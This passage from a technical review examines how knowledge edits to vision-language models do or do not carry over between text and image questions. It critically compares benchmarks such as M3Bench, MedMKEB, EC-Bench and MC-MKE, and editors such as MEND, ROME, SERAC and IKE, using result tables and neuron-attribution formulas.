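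Another M3Bench test does the reverse of WATERBIRD-EDIT, keeping the surroundings similar while the finding may change. It edits the model's answer about one scan and then asks about a later scan of the same patient. In one case, an edit correctly taught the model that a patient had lung consolidation, but the model still reported it on a scan taken three months later, when the lungs were healthy. The edit may have depended on features of the patient that both scans shared. After single edits, scores on this test ranged from 21% to 66%, where 100% would mean that edits introduced no errors on later scans.

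### Why two medical benchmarks disagree

*MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher generality on some of the same models. Its 6,987 edits each replace a correct answer about a medical image with a similar but false one. The language model DeepSeek-V3 reworded the questions, and the second image was chosen at random from those that show the same medical entity.

On LLaVA-Med, MEND scored 97.0% for text generality and 97.2% for image generality, compared with 33% and 29% in M3Bench. Part of the difference may be due to teacher forcing, which Zhu and colleagues wrote their own scoring code to avoid. Xu and colleagues used an existing library, EasyEdit.

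But the two studies also trained MEND differently. Xu and colleagues trained it for 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. Zhu and colleagues made one pass through their training edits at a learning rate 50,000 times as high, and their MEND corrected only 26% of the edited questions on LLaVA-Med. Because it usually failed on the edited questions themselves, these results are weak evidence about how well MEND's edits generalize.

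In both benchmarks, an edit can succeed on new images while severely damaging other answers. In MedMKEB, fine-tuning the last language layer of LLaVA-Med gave 90.5% image generality but 3.4% image locality. Some editors also do worse on medical models in both benchmarks. SERAC's text generality in MedMKEB was above 99% on all three general models but between 35% and 58% on the medical ones. In M3Bench, LoRA repaired 81% of reworded questions on both general models and 67% to 79% on the medical ones.

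Xu and colleagues also tested rewordings designed to mislead the model with false appeals to authority, extra symptoms, irrelevant patient history or vague language. One example was "According to the latest WHO guideline, what disease is shown in the CT scan?" After editing with MEND, LLaVA-Med still gave the new answer 94.6% of the time. SERAC's score on the same model fell from 57.6% on ordinary rewordings to 36.0%, and Knowledge Editor's score on BioMed-Qwen2-VL fell from 55.2% to 4.2%.

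## Whether a fact edited in text reaches questions about images

A model edited in text to name William Gibson as the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* may still output "John Fowles" when shown the book's cover. Fang and colleagues found that the new answer carried over to images in 26% to 100% of cases, depending on the editing method, but some of the highest scores are misleading.

### Testing text edits with pictures

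Fang and colleagues built their benchmark from MQuAKE, a text-only set of facts and multi-step questions. They searched Google for each subject's name, filtered the results by hand, kept the five most relevant pictures and used two of them in the benchmark. They used GPT-4o to identify each subject's type, so that they could replace the subject's name in a question with a phrase such as "the book in the image". The benchmark has 3,676 examples, 2,352 for training editors and 1,324 for testing them.

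They applied five editors to BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. Their main results cover only the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and they describe the other two models' results as largely consistent with these. The table shows LLaVA's scores after text edits, in percent. Stability is their test of whether the model still answers the same question correctly about a different subject.

| Editor | Reliability, text questions | Transfer to picture questions | Stability, text | Stability, pictures | Image locality |
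|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 32.3 | 30.7 | 38.6 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 20.2 | 1.0 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 46.1 | 89.3 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 57.9 | 88.5 |

ROME and SERAC did worst, as we might expect, because both tie the edit to a title that the picture question doesn't contain. Fang and colleagues attribute the drops for MEND and SERAC to the networks these editors add, which were trained only on text. MEND could also be trained on picture questions, which might improve its score.

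With IKE, the model can copy the answer from the prompt without recognising the cover. It seems to do this whatever the picture shows, since IKE also changed 99% of its answers about unrelated pictures.

The choice of picture made almost no difference. When Fang and colleagues used the second picture of each subject, no editor's transfer score changed by more than 0.7 points. Questions that needed a further fact, such as the author's country, were much harder. Fine-tuning scored 21.3% on these questions when they used pictures, even though the model nearly always gave the new author. IKE scored 48.7% when the question named the book and 24.9% when it showed the cover.

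### The same question about another book

For each stability question, GPT-4o supplied another subject of the same type and the correct answer, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird* and Harper Lee. The researchers then found pictures of the new subject in the same way as before.

After fine-tuning, LLaVA scored 99.3% for transfer and 30.7% for stability. A model that answered "William Gibson" to every question about a book's author would score 100% and 0%. LLaVA's stability was only 32.3% even on questions without pictures, so the problem isn't specific to images. Fine-tuning seems to attach the new answer to the form of the question. "Who is the author of the book in the image?" has nearly the same form, so the model can answer "William Gibson" without recognising the cover.

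A good edit has to pass both tests, and the share of edits that passed both can't exceed the lower of the two scores. This limit is 46.1% for MEND, 30.7% for fine-tuning, 30.6% for ROME, 20.2% for IKE and 14.4% for SERAC. Fine-tuning and ROME are almost 70 points apart on transfer but have nearly the same limit.

The main results don't include stability scores for the unedited LLaVA, which may be unable to name some of the authors or identify some of the covers. Even a perfect editor might therefore score well below 100%. But the test used the same questions for every editor, and ROME's 57.9% suggests that fine-tuning lowered the model's stability score by at least 27 points.

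Fang and colleagues also made and tested the edits with pictures. MEND's reliability was then 97.8%, but its stability fell to 14.4%, compared with 46.1% after text edits. Fine-tuning's stability fell to 6.5%. One advantage of editing in text is that the edit names the novel, whereas an image edit trains the model on the words "the book in the image", which fit any cover.

### Neurons that both questions use

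To explain these results, Fang and colleagues identified the neurons that the model relies on for each question. In the feed-forward formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$, each number in $\sigma(W_1 h)$ is the activation of one neuron. They raise a neuron's activation from zero to its usual value $\bar w$ in $m = 10$ steps and estimate the total effect on the probability $P$ of the answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

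A neuron counts as important if its score exceeds 0.15. They find the important neurons for the full picture question ("Who is the author of the book in the image?"), the recognition question ("What is the book in the image?") and the text question that names the novel. They then compare these sets, written here as $N_{\text{full}}$, $N_{\text{rec}}$ and $N_{\text{text}}$:

$$M_1 = \frac{|N_{\text{text}} \cap N_{\text{full}}|}{|N_{\text{full}}|} \qquad M_3 = \frac{|N_{\text{rec}} \cap N_{\text{full}}|}{|N_{\text{rec}}|}$$

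If the full question depends on 20 neurons and four of them also matter for the text question, $M_1$ is 0.2. We can call $M_1$ the fact overlap. $M_3$, the picture overlap, is the share of the recognition neurons that also matter for the full question. A low $M_3$ suggests that the model makes little use of the picture.

The researchers compared facts with a fact overlap of at least 0.15 and facts with an overlap of at most 0.05:

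| Facts | Editor | Fact overlap | Picture overlap | Transfer to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | ROME | 0.181 | 0.064 | 0.757 |
| Low overlap | ROME | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| High overlap | Fine-tuning | 0.228 | 0.031 | 0.998 |
| Low overlap | Fine-tuning | 0.208 | 0.022 | 0.993 |

ROME edits carried over to picture questions in about three quarters of cases when the overlap was high and almost never when it was low. We would expect this if an edit reaches a picture question only when the model answers it with the same parts it uses for the text question. Fine-tuning edits had high fact overlap in both groups and almost always carried over.

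Fang and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that fine-tuning links the question's words directly to the answer and bypasses the picture. They infer this from fine-tuning's low picture overlap. But in the low-overlap group, ROME's picture overlap of 0.028 is about as low as fine-tuning's, and the model edited with ROME almost never gave the new answer. Low picture overlap is therefore not enough to identify a shortcut, and fine-tuning's poor stability is better evidence of one.

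The link between fact overlap and transfer doesn't prove that overlap causes transfer. Fang and colleagues don't make clear whether they sorted the facts by overlap before or after the ROME edit. If they sorted them afterwards, transfer could have caused the overlap. A successful edit makes the model answer "William Gibson" to both questions, and neurons that promote "Gibson" would then appear in both sets. A third factor could also cause both overlap and transfer. For instance, a cover with a clearly printed title might activate the same neurons as the typed title and also be easier to recognise. Researchers could test the explanation directly by switching off the shared neurons and checking whether transfer disappears.

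Fang and colleagues also compared cases where the model wrongly gave the edited answer to the stability question with cases where it answered that question correctly. Transfer was 78.8% in the first group and 35.1% in the second. This raises doubts about ROME's successes, because edits that change the answer for the right picture often change it for the wrong ones too. The two picture questions also shared more neurons in the first group (an overlap of 0.65, compared with 0.47), but we would expect more overlap when two questions get the same answer.

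### Facts the model knows in both forms

A text edit can fail on a picture simply because the model doesn't recognise what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by screening their facts before editing. They kept a fact only if their models could answer the text question, recognise the subject in a picture and answer the combined question. They then made 982 text edits, each with a black image as a placeholder, and asked about the same facts using real pictures. Each cell gives reliability on the text question, transfer to pictures, and locality, in percent:

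| Editor | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language part | 99.5 / 90.4 / 4.0 | 97.4 / 91.2 / 2.0 |
| MEND, language part | 66.5 / 55.9 / 79.3 | 2.9 / 3.3 / 77.0 |
| IKE | 81.1 / 73.7 / 94.2 | 30.6 / 21.2 / 91.3 |
| SERAC | 99.5 / 90.4 / 89.5 | 97.4 / 91.2 / 91.4 |

On InstructBLIP, MEND and IKE score only 7 to 11 points lower on questions about images than on text questions. The screening may have helped, but these models also differ from the one in Fang and colleagues' main results. We can learn little from MEND's low transfer on MiniGPT-v2, because MEND rarely changed the answer to the text question there.

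SERAC's transfer score is above 90% here, compared with 26.1% in Fang and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues built it differently, using CLIP in the classifier and replacing the small counterfactual model with a copy of the main model fine-tuned on the edit. SERAC's reliability and transfer scores are identical to those of fine-tuning, so the classifier apparently sent every reliability and transfer question to the fine-tuned copy. It sent most unrelated questions to the original model, which kept locality near 90%.

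This result does not establish that the transfer problem is solved, because the locality questions differ from the edit in both subject and relation and use a black image. None of them pairs another novel's cover with a question about its author. A classifier that accepted every question about the author of a pictured book could get the same scores but fail a stability test.

### Recognising the picture too late

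Even when a model recognises a picture, it may recall less about the subject than it would from the name. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 unedited models and counted only questions about pictures that each model had identified correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of them correctly, while its original language backbone answered 30% correctly when given the name. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The drop was two percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and there was none for Gemma 3 12B.

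They then estimated which layers the models relied on. When the question contained a name, the backbones relied on early layers at the name's tokens and on middle-to-late layers at the last token. When it used a picture instead, the LLaVA models relied only on the middle-to-late layers at the last token, while Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 used early layers as well. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the hidden states at each layer. For the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in later ones, while for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 they did well at every layer.

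Part of this evidence comes from an intervention, unlike the neuron overlaps. Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the backbone answered correctly and LLaVA got wrong, then copied the backbone's early feed-forward outputs for the name into LLaVA. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions.

They made no edits, but their results suggest a reason for ROME's poor transfer. ROME changes a feed-forward layer that retrieves facts about the title. If LLaVA recognises the cover only after that layer, the edit comes too early to help. By the same reasoning, a ROME edit might transfer better in Qwen2.5-VL or Gemma 3. The findings also add to the doubt that LLaVA recalls facts about a picture in the very early layers that Basu and colleagues traced.

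The gap between text and image questions persists in newer models. In Nikandrou and colleagues' tests of unedited models, accuracy on encyclopedic questions about cultural items was about 8 to 28 points lower when the item was shown in an image instead of named in the question, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. Some of this drop probably reflects failures to recognise the item, since recognition was difficult for all the models.

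### From edited text to generated images

Some models can generate pictures as well as read them. Gao, Yang and colleagues (*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, 2026) tested whether text edits to such models also change the pictures they generate. For example, would a model edited to say that apples are blue also draw a blue apple?

Generating a picture differs from reading one because the prompt, such as "a picture of an apple", already names the subject, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. The backbone's hidden states for the prompt guide a diffusion transformer, a network that produces a picture by removing random noise step by step. An edit that changes an apple's colour from red to blue succeeds in text once "blue" becomes more likely than "red" as the next word. To change the picture, the edit has to alter the hidden states enough to affect the diffusion transformer,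 even though the prompt doesn't mention colour.

The UNIKE benchmark covers 2,971 subjects, with 964 edits to visible attributes such as colour and shape and 2,007 to relations such as location and occupation. The prompts for pictures reveal neither the old answer nor the new one. Another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judges whether each picture matches the edited fact. The benchmark is unrelated to the editor UniKE from *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*.

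Gao and colleagues made the edits sequentially, using MEMIT and two related editors, PMET and AlphaEdit. All three changed feed-forward layers in the language backbone. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that the model's usual inputs hardly use. In BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, the same backbone processes text and guides image generation, which leaves fewer unused directions, so the researchers had to loosen this restriction.

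For each model, the table shows the editor with the best direct image score. Scores are in percent. The last two columns come from a second procedure, in which the edited model first writes out the information it has about the subject and then includes this text in the prompt for the picture.

| Model and editor | New answer in text | Correct picture, direct | New fact in the written reasoning | Correct picture after reasoning |
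|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B, PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit | 76.4 | 11.5 | 58.9 | 17.9 |

The paper's abstract contrasts text success of about 92% with picture success of at most 18.5%. These figures come from different models, though the gap is large in both cases. The 92% is AlphaEdit's score for relations alone on OmniGen2, where only 13.2% of the pictures were correct. The 18.5% is PMET's overall score on BLIP3o-4B, where text success was 76.3%.

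Failed transfer explains only part of the gap between the text and image scores. The text score requires only the first token of the new answer, whereas the picture has to show the whole change clearly. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the models succeed when the prompt directly asks for a blue apple, so we can't tell how many failures come from poor drawing. Shape was the hardest attribute, even though the models could often state the new shape. Some relations, such as who created something, are hard to show in a picture at all.

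The edits were fragile in text too. For attributes, the benchmark starts with a plain statement about a peacock's pattern, followed by the peacock in its natural habitat, scenes containing several things, and finally a scarf inspired by the peacock. Success in text fell by about 70% as soon as the prompt added a realistic setting, even though it still named the bird and the attribute. Some of the failures with images may therefore come from the same sensitivity to wording.

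### Stating the fact before drawing

Asking the model to reason first improved the overall picture score for every combination of model and editor. The largest gain was 18.6 points, for PMET on Ovis-U1, but PMET gained only 0.8 points on BLIP3o-4B.

In one example, an edit changes a peacock's plumage from eye-spots to a floral pattern. The edited Ovis-U1 first describes flowers, leaves and vines on the bird, then passes that description to the diffusion transformer. The new pattern is now in the prompt, so the edit no longer has to change the picture through subtle differences in hidden states. Even so, fewer than a third of the pictures were correct.

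Naming the novel before giving its author might similarly help a model answer questions about pictures, because the title would then be in the text, where a ROME edit could take effect. Venhoff and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of the unedited Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their picture questions from 28% to 43%. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28% to 37%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%.

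Gao and colleagues attribute the direct method's failures to the path between the backbone and the diffusion transformer. On 100 cases edited with PMET, they measured how much the signal to the diffusion transformer changed, using one minus the cosine similarity to the unedited model's signal:

| Model | Change, direct | Change after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 0.031 | 0.064 |
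| OmniGen2 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

After reasoning, the signal changed most in Ovis-U1, which also had the largest gain in correct pictures. BLIP3o-4B had the smallest change and the smallest gain for PMET. This pattern fits the proposed explanation, but it covers only three models. The size of the change also doesn't show whether the signal moved towards the right picture.

Their explanation for Ovis-U1 relies heavily on a fixed projection that compresses the backbone's output from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 before it reaches the diffusion transformer. The projection keeps about 35% of the edit's squared length, close to the 37.5% expected for a change in a random direction. It probably weakens the edit, but the edit's effect on the hidden states was already much smaller in Ovis-U1 than in the other models before the projection, so the projection can't explain that difference. OmniGen2 has no such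 projection, yet its direct picture score was less than two points higher.

The gap also exists in the opposite direction. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes models that learned facts only by training to generate pictures. They could use some of these facts in text, but many appeared only in their pictures.

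## Whether an edit made through an image reaches text questions and further facts

Suppose we edit a model to identify a photograph of Joe Biden as Donald Trump. It should answer further questions about that photograph with facts about Trump, but its answers to text-only questions about Biden should stay the same.

A binding edit like this can fail because the model gives the new name but doesn't use it to answer other questions about the photo, or because it also uses the new name in text-only questions, where it doesn't belong. Standard text locality tests miss the second failure because they include no questions about Biden.

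### Three further questions after a binding edit

EC-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, tests for both failures. It uses 1,545 binding edits from VLKEB's test set, such as making a model identify a photo of the actor Jack Webb as another actor, Joseph Cotten. Each edit comes with three kinds of further questions.

The confusion question replaces the picture in the edited question with the old name, so "Who is the actor featured in this image?" becomes "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" If the model answers "Joseph Cotten", it shows what the EC-Bench researchers call entity identity confusion.

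The old-binding question checks whether the model still treats the photo as one of Webb. It shows the photo and asks whether the man is best known for playing (A) Joe Friday, Webb's character, or (B) Holly Martins, Cotten's. The new-binding question also shows the photo but asks for a fact about Cotten, such as where he died. EC-Bench takes these questions from VLKEB's portability set.

The researchers suspect that many edits leave the binding alone and create a shortcut. The model still recognises Webb in the photo, but it has learned to output "Joseph Cotten" wherever it would have output "Jack Webb". The two possibilities predict different answers:

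| Question | If the binding changed | If the model learned a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Photo: who is the actor? | Joseph Cotten | Joseph Cotten |
| Text: who is the actor Jack Webb? | Jack Webb | Joseph Cotten |
| Photo: Joe Friday or Holly Martins? | Holly Martins | Joe Friday |
| Photo: where did he die? | Where Cotten died | Where Webb died |

Only the first question appears in an ordinary reliability test, and it can't tell the two apart.

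### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The table shows percentage scores for single edits to LLaVA-1.5. A good edit should keep confusion at the unedited level, lower the old-binding score and raise the new-binding score. The backbone has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

| Editor and location | Reliability | Confusion | Old binding | New binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
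| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| MEND, connector | 70.7 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 |

When MEND edits its usual layers, 29 to 31, the model names Cotten both when shown the photo and when asked about Webb in text. The old-binding score hardly changes, and the model answers questions about Cotten from the photo no better than the unedited model does. A shortcut would produce these same results. Fine-tuning layer 31 causes just as much confusion. It lowers the old-binding score by 20 points, but it also lowers the new-binding score, which looks more like general damage than a new identity.

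The confusion score is 26.1% even before any edit, when a model should not be expected to call Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten". This is probably because EC-Bench scores token accuracy under teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of the target after being given the ones before it. For example, one edit changes County Tipperary to County Waterford, and its confusion question is "What Irish county is County Tipperary?" If the target's tokens are "County", "Water" and "ford", a model that would answer "County Tipperary" can still predict "County" and "ford" correctly and score 67% without confusing the two counties.

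Scores near 100% are harder to dismiss. If no name has more than ten tokens, an answer with an error loses at least a tenth of its credit, so a score of 99.1% means at most 9% of the answers contain an error. The rest would also start with the new name in free generation if the model always picks its most likely token.

The confusion question has no picture, so no connector edit can change the confusion score, and both connector edits leave it at 26.1%. The other two probes are more informative, and fine-tuning the connector does best on both. But it preserves only 18.8% of answers about look-alike pictures, so the new identity probably spread to many other photos.

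### What the probes can't separate

The old-binding question always lists the old entity's answer as option A. A model that always picks A would score 100%, so a bias toward A could account for some of LLaVA's 92.2%. It would also explain why MEND edits leave the score unchanged. Swapping the two answers in half the questions would show whether LLaVA has this bias.

Some of the questions are also wrong. For the County Waterford edit, the model must choose between the provinces of (A) Munster and (B) Leinster. Waterford and Tipperary are both in Munster, so a perfectly edited model would answer A and be scored as still following the old binding.

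The confusion score has a different problem. "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" closely resembles the edited question, so a model might answer "Joseph Cotten" because of the wording and not because it has linked Cotten to Webb. It might then give the same answer for a third actor, such as Lily Tomlin, but EC-Bench has no question that tests this. Fang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often attaches a new answer to the form of a question in this way.

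MEND is less likely to have this problem, since it kept 86.8% of the answers to questions about other pictures. But those questions don't always resemble the edit. For example, the image locality question for the Webb edit is about an educational institution.

The mPLUG-Owl2 results give another reason for doubt, because editors that never touch the model's weights also cause confusion. The last two columns compare text locality in EC-Bench with the figures that Huang and colleagues reported for VLKEB:

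| Editor | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Text locality, EC-Bench | Text locality, VLKEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.3 | 84.7 | 43.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 98.0 | 83.6 | 37.2 | 57.5 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning, vision encoder | 28.3 | 29.4 | 52.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Knowledge Editor | 55.6 | 86.1 | 46.8 | 82.2 | 55.8 |
| MEND | 78.4 | 84.6 | 43.8 | 86.9 | 99.6 |
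| SERAC | 78.2 | 84.9 | 54.4 | 40.1 | 100 |
| IKE | 64.8 | 26.7 | 64.8 | 44.6 | 64.9 |

IKE and SERAC can't have created a link between Webb and Cotten in the original weights. More likely, the model (or SERAC's counterfactual model) copies "Joseph Cotten" from the stored edit when it gets a similar question. IKE does best on both binding probes, presumably because the prompt identifies the person in the picture. But the same prompt leads to wrong answers about Webb.

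### Why SERAC's text locality fell

SERAC's text locality on mPLUG-Owl2 is 40.1% in EC-Bench, which means that at least 59.9% of the text questions went to the counterfactual model. It is 99.97% in VLKEB, where SERAC's classifier rejected nearly all the trivia questions.

A difference in training might explain this. The EC-Bench paper reports using Huang and colleagues' settings, but it lists a limit of 50,000 training steps for SERAC on this model, compared with their 20,000.

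But the drop isn't limited to SERAC. Both groups fine-tuned layer 31 of LLaVA for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and their results for reliability (99.4% and 99.6%) and image locality (24.3% and 29.2%) are close, but text locality is 59.3% in EC-Bench and 86.3% in VLKEB. Fine-tuning has no classifier that could fail, so the text questions probably differ, even though EC-Bench says it takes its standard test data from VLKEB. Questions that resemble the edits more closely would lower the scores for fine-tuning, MEND and SERAC. On mPLUG-Owl2, Knowledge Editor had higher text locality in EC-Bench than in VLKEB, but its edits also succeeded less often (79.4% against 89.1%), so they may have changed the model less.

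### Editing earlier layers

The EC-Bench researchers reasoned that an edit should come before the model has finished identifying the entity. An edit at that stage could change how the model identifies the entity from a picture, while a later edit could change only what follows from that identification, whether the entity was pictured or named.

When LLaVA was fine-tuned at different depths, confusion stayed fairly low for edits in the first few layers, rose faster in the middle layers and approached 100% in the deep layers. Moving the edit from layer 31 to layer 5 cut confusion from 99.1% to 45.1% and raised the new-binding score from 33.7% to 53.4%. Text locality also rose from 59.3% to 80.5%, but text generality fell from 99.1% to 92.9%.

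MEND improved less. The paper calls its new location in LLaVA, layers 15 to 17, shallow, but those layers are in the middle of the backbone. Confusion fell to 59.7%, still 34 points above the unedited model, and the old-binding score didn't fall at all. The edit spread less into text but didn't do much more to change what the model takes the photo to show.

The MiniGPT-4 results are less clear because the earlier edits often failed:

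| Editor and location | Reliability | Confusion | Old binding | New binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.4 | 31.8 | 73.0 | 38.1 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 100.0 | 69.7 | 51.0 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 10 | 82.2 | 42.3 | 76.2 | 46.3 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.4 | 94.2 | 76.9 | 37.6 |
| MEND, layers 1–3 | 87.2 | 42.9 | 72.0 | 42.0 |

Some of the drop comes from failed edits, which can't cause confusion. All eight figures the paper reports for MEND on MiniGPT-4's connector are identical to those for fine-tuning the connector. This is probably a copying error, because the two methods' results differ when the researchers score by probability (81.9% and 99.9% for reliability).

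The researchers take the bend in LLaVA's confusion curve as the point where the model identifies an entity, and note that it matches the layers Venhoff and colleagues found. Another explanation would produce a similar curve. An edit closer to the output can more directly raise the probability of "Joseph Cotten" for any question that begins "Who is the actor", whichever actor the question names. Asking about a third actor after edits at each depth would help distinguish the two explanations.

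### How MC-MKE tests consistency

A low new-binding score doesn't prove that an edit failed, since the model may never have known where Cotten died. In MC-MKE, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by first screening for facts the model knows. They score by exact match and accept an average of 18 names for each answer.

The dataset combines text facts from MQuAKE with pictures of each subject, collected from Google and filtered with CLIP. For Germany, the screening questions were "Which continent is Germany located in?", "Which Country is shown in the picture?" and "Which continent is the Country in the picture located in?" LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 each had to answer all three correctly.

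The test set has 920 binding edits, which correspond to misrecognition. It also has 982 text edits and 982 image edits to relational facts, which correspond to misreading.

After a binding edit, a model is consistent if its further answers about the picture fit the new identity. In one example, an edit identifies a pictured book as *The Pilgrim's Progress*, so the model should say that the book in the picture was written in English. Zhang and colleagues chose new entities only from the screened facts, so the original models already knew the answers to these further questions. They left out cases where the answer is the same for the old and new entities.

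For relational facts, consistency means that an edit made through an image also holds in text (cross-modal transfer). For example, after an image edit that makes Sanskrit the language of the novel *Invisible Man*, the test question identifies the novel by name in text. To mark the edit as relational, the training example includes the reason "The official work language of the book in the picture has changed."

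### Results by editor and type of edit

Each cell shows reliability, then consistency, in percent. LLaVA-OV is LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model that Zhang and colleagues added later. For fine-tuning, "Language" means the last layer of the backbone.

| Model and editor | Binding edit | Text edit, relational | Image edit, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, fine-tuning, connector | 89.6 / 38.1 | 91.8 / 87.6 | 84.8 / 76.4 |
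| InstructBLIP, fine-tuning, language | 98.5 / 9.1 | 99.5 / 90.4 | 91.7 / 86.5 |
| InstructBLIP, MEND, vision | 32.4 / 18.4 | 13.6 / 3.9 | 24.1 / 5.5 |
| InstructBLIP, MEND, language | 88.6 / 9.5 | 66.5 / 55.9 | 70.6 / 50.5 |
| InstructBLIP, IKE | 68.3 / 49.1 | 81.1 / 73.7 | 71.6 / 48.2 |
| MiniGPT-v2, fine-tuning, connector | 98.0 / 16.7 | 98.8 / 31.7 | 99.0 / 24.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2, fine-tuning, language | 95.8 / 8.7 | 97.4 / 91.2 | 88.5 / 84.3 |
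| MiniGPT-v2, IKE | 47.6 / 60.6 | 30.6 / 21.2 | 62.7 / 21.5 |
| LLaVA-OV, fine-tuning, connector | 99.7 / 43.6 | 99.7 / 12.0 | 96.4 / 5.0 |
| LLaVA-OV, fine-tuning, language | 100.0 / 10.6 | 100.0 / 98.8 | 99.3 / 98.9 |
| LLaVA-OV, IKE | 21.4 / 40.5 | 41.3 / 28.0 | 19.4 / 12.0 |

After a binding edit to the language backbone, fine-tuned models nearly always gave the new name but used it correctly in only 9% to 11% of cases. Editing the connector instead raised correct use to between 17% and 44%. EC-Bench shows the same ranking on LLaVA, where the failures are harder to attribute to the models not knowing the facts. The connector edit preserved 83.2% of unrelated answers on LLaVA-OV but only 0.3% on InstructBLIP.

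IKE had the highest consistency after binding edits on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. With IKE, MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-OV produced facts about the new entity more often than its name, which is odd because the prompt contains the name. They may have given the name in a form that failed the exact-match rule.

For image edits to relational facts, the language backbone seems the better place to edit. After fine-tuning, the new answer carried over to text questions in 84% to 99% of cases (consistency). But only 2% to 5% of unrelated answers were preserved (locality), and Zhang and colleagues warn that high consistency without high locality may come from overfitting. The text question has the same answer as the edited question, so a model that answers "Sanskrit" to everything passes. Repeating the trained answer doesn't help after a binding edit, because the consistency question has a different answer.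 MEND's consistency of 50.5% on InstructBLIP is more credible because its locality was 64.8%.

The 76.4% for InstructBLIP's connector is also misleading because it depends on the black image that accompanies each text question. Unlike the other two connectors, InstructBLIP's also processes the words of the question, which may explain how editing it can attach an answer to a question even when the image is black.

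SERAC again matched fine-tuning on reliability and consistency, and it preserved 90% to 99% of unrelated answers after image edits to relational facts, so it seems to avoid the trade-off between consistency and locality. But its text generality was 26% on InstructBLIP, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. Its classifier accepted "Invisible Man was written in the language of" but rejected many rewordings, such as "Which language was the book in the picture written in?" The accepted prompt repeats the edit's wording, so the classifier probably relies more on how a question is worded than on which book it is about.

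### Missing transfer and unwanted transfer

The table sorts the main failures by the kind of edit:

| Image edit | What the model does afterwards | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Gives the new name for the photo but the old entity's facts | Missing transfer |
| Binding | Gives the new name when asked about the old entity in text | Unwanted transfer |
| Relational | Gives the old answer when the question names the subject | Missing transfer |
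| Relational | Gives the new answer for a different subject | Unwanted transfer |

Edits made in the last language layers often spread to answers where they are wrong and fail to reach answers where they are needed. For example, MEND's edits to LLaVA wrongly put Cotten's name into answers about Webb but added almost nothing to answers about the photo, where the name was needed. Edits made in the connector fail to carry over to further facts and wrongly affect answers about other pictures.

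When relational edits are made through images, those that change the connector don't carry over to questions they should affect, as LLaVA-OV's score of 5.0% shows. Fine-tuning the last language layer mostly causes edits to change answers that should stay the same, which its high consistency scores don't reveal. IKE's consistency of 12% to 48% on these edits reflects a failure to carry over, although some of the edits failed on the original question too.

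## Separate routes inside the model, and editors that write to both

Fu and colleagues edited InstructBLIP with SERAC and then asked about each edited fact. SERAC scored 99.63% when the question included a picture of the subject as well as its name, but 28.10% when the same question was asked in text alone. They call this "editing decoupling failure" and argue that models use different neurons for the two kinds of question, so an edit made through one kind doesn't reach the other. Their editor, DECODE, edits both groups of neurons.

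### Three forms of one question

To find these neurons, Fu and colleagues took facts from MMKE-Bench and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a question about each fact in three forms. For example, these are the questions about the Angora rabbit:

| Form | Picture | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Text | None | What is the country of origin of the Angora rabbit? |
| Picture | The rabbit | What is the country of origin of the rabbit in the photo? |
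| Combined | The rabbit | What is the country of origin of the Angora rabbit? |

They then rank the neurons by how strongly each one directly promotes the answer. In the feed-forward formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$, neuron $i$ has an activation $a_i$ and adds $a_i w_i$ to the hidden state, where $w_i$ is the neuron's column of $W_2$. If $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $t$ as the next token, the neuron's contribution score is

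$$s_{i,t} = a_i\,(u_t \cdot w_i)$$

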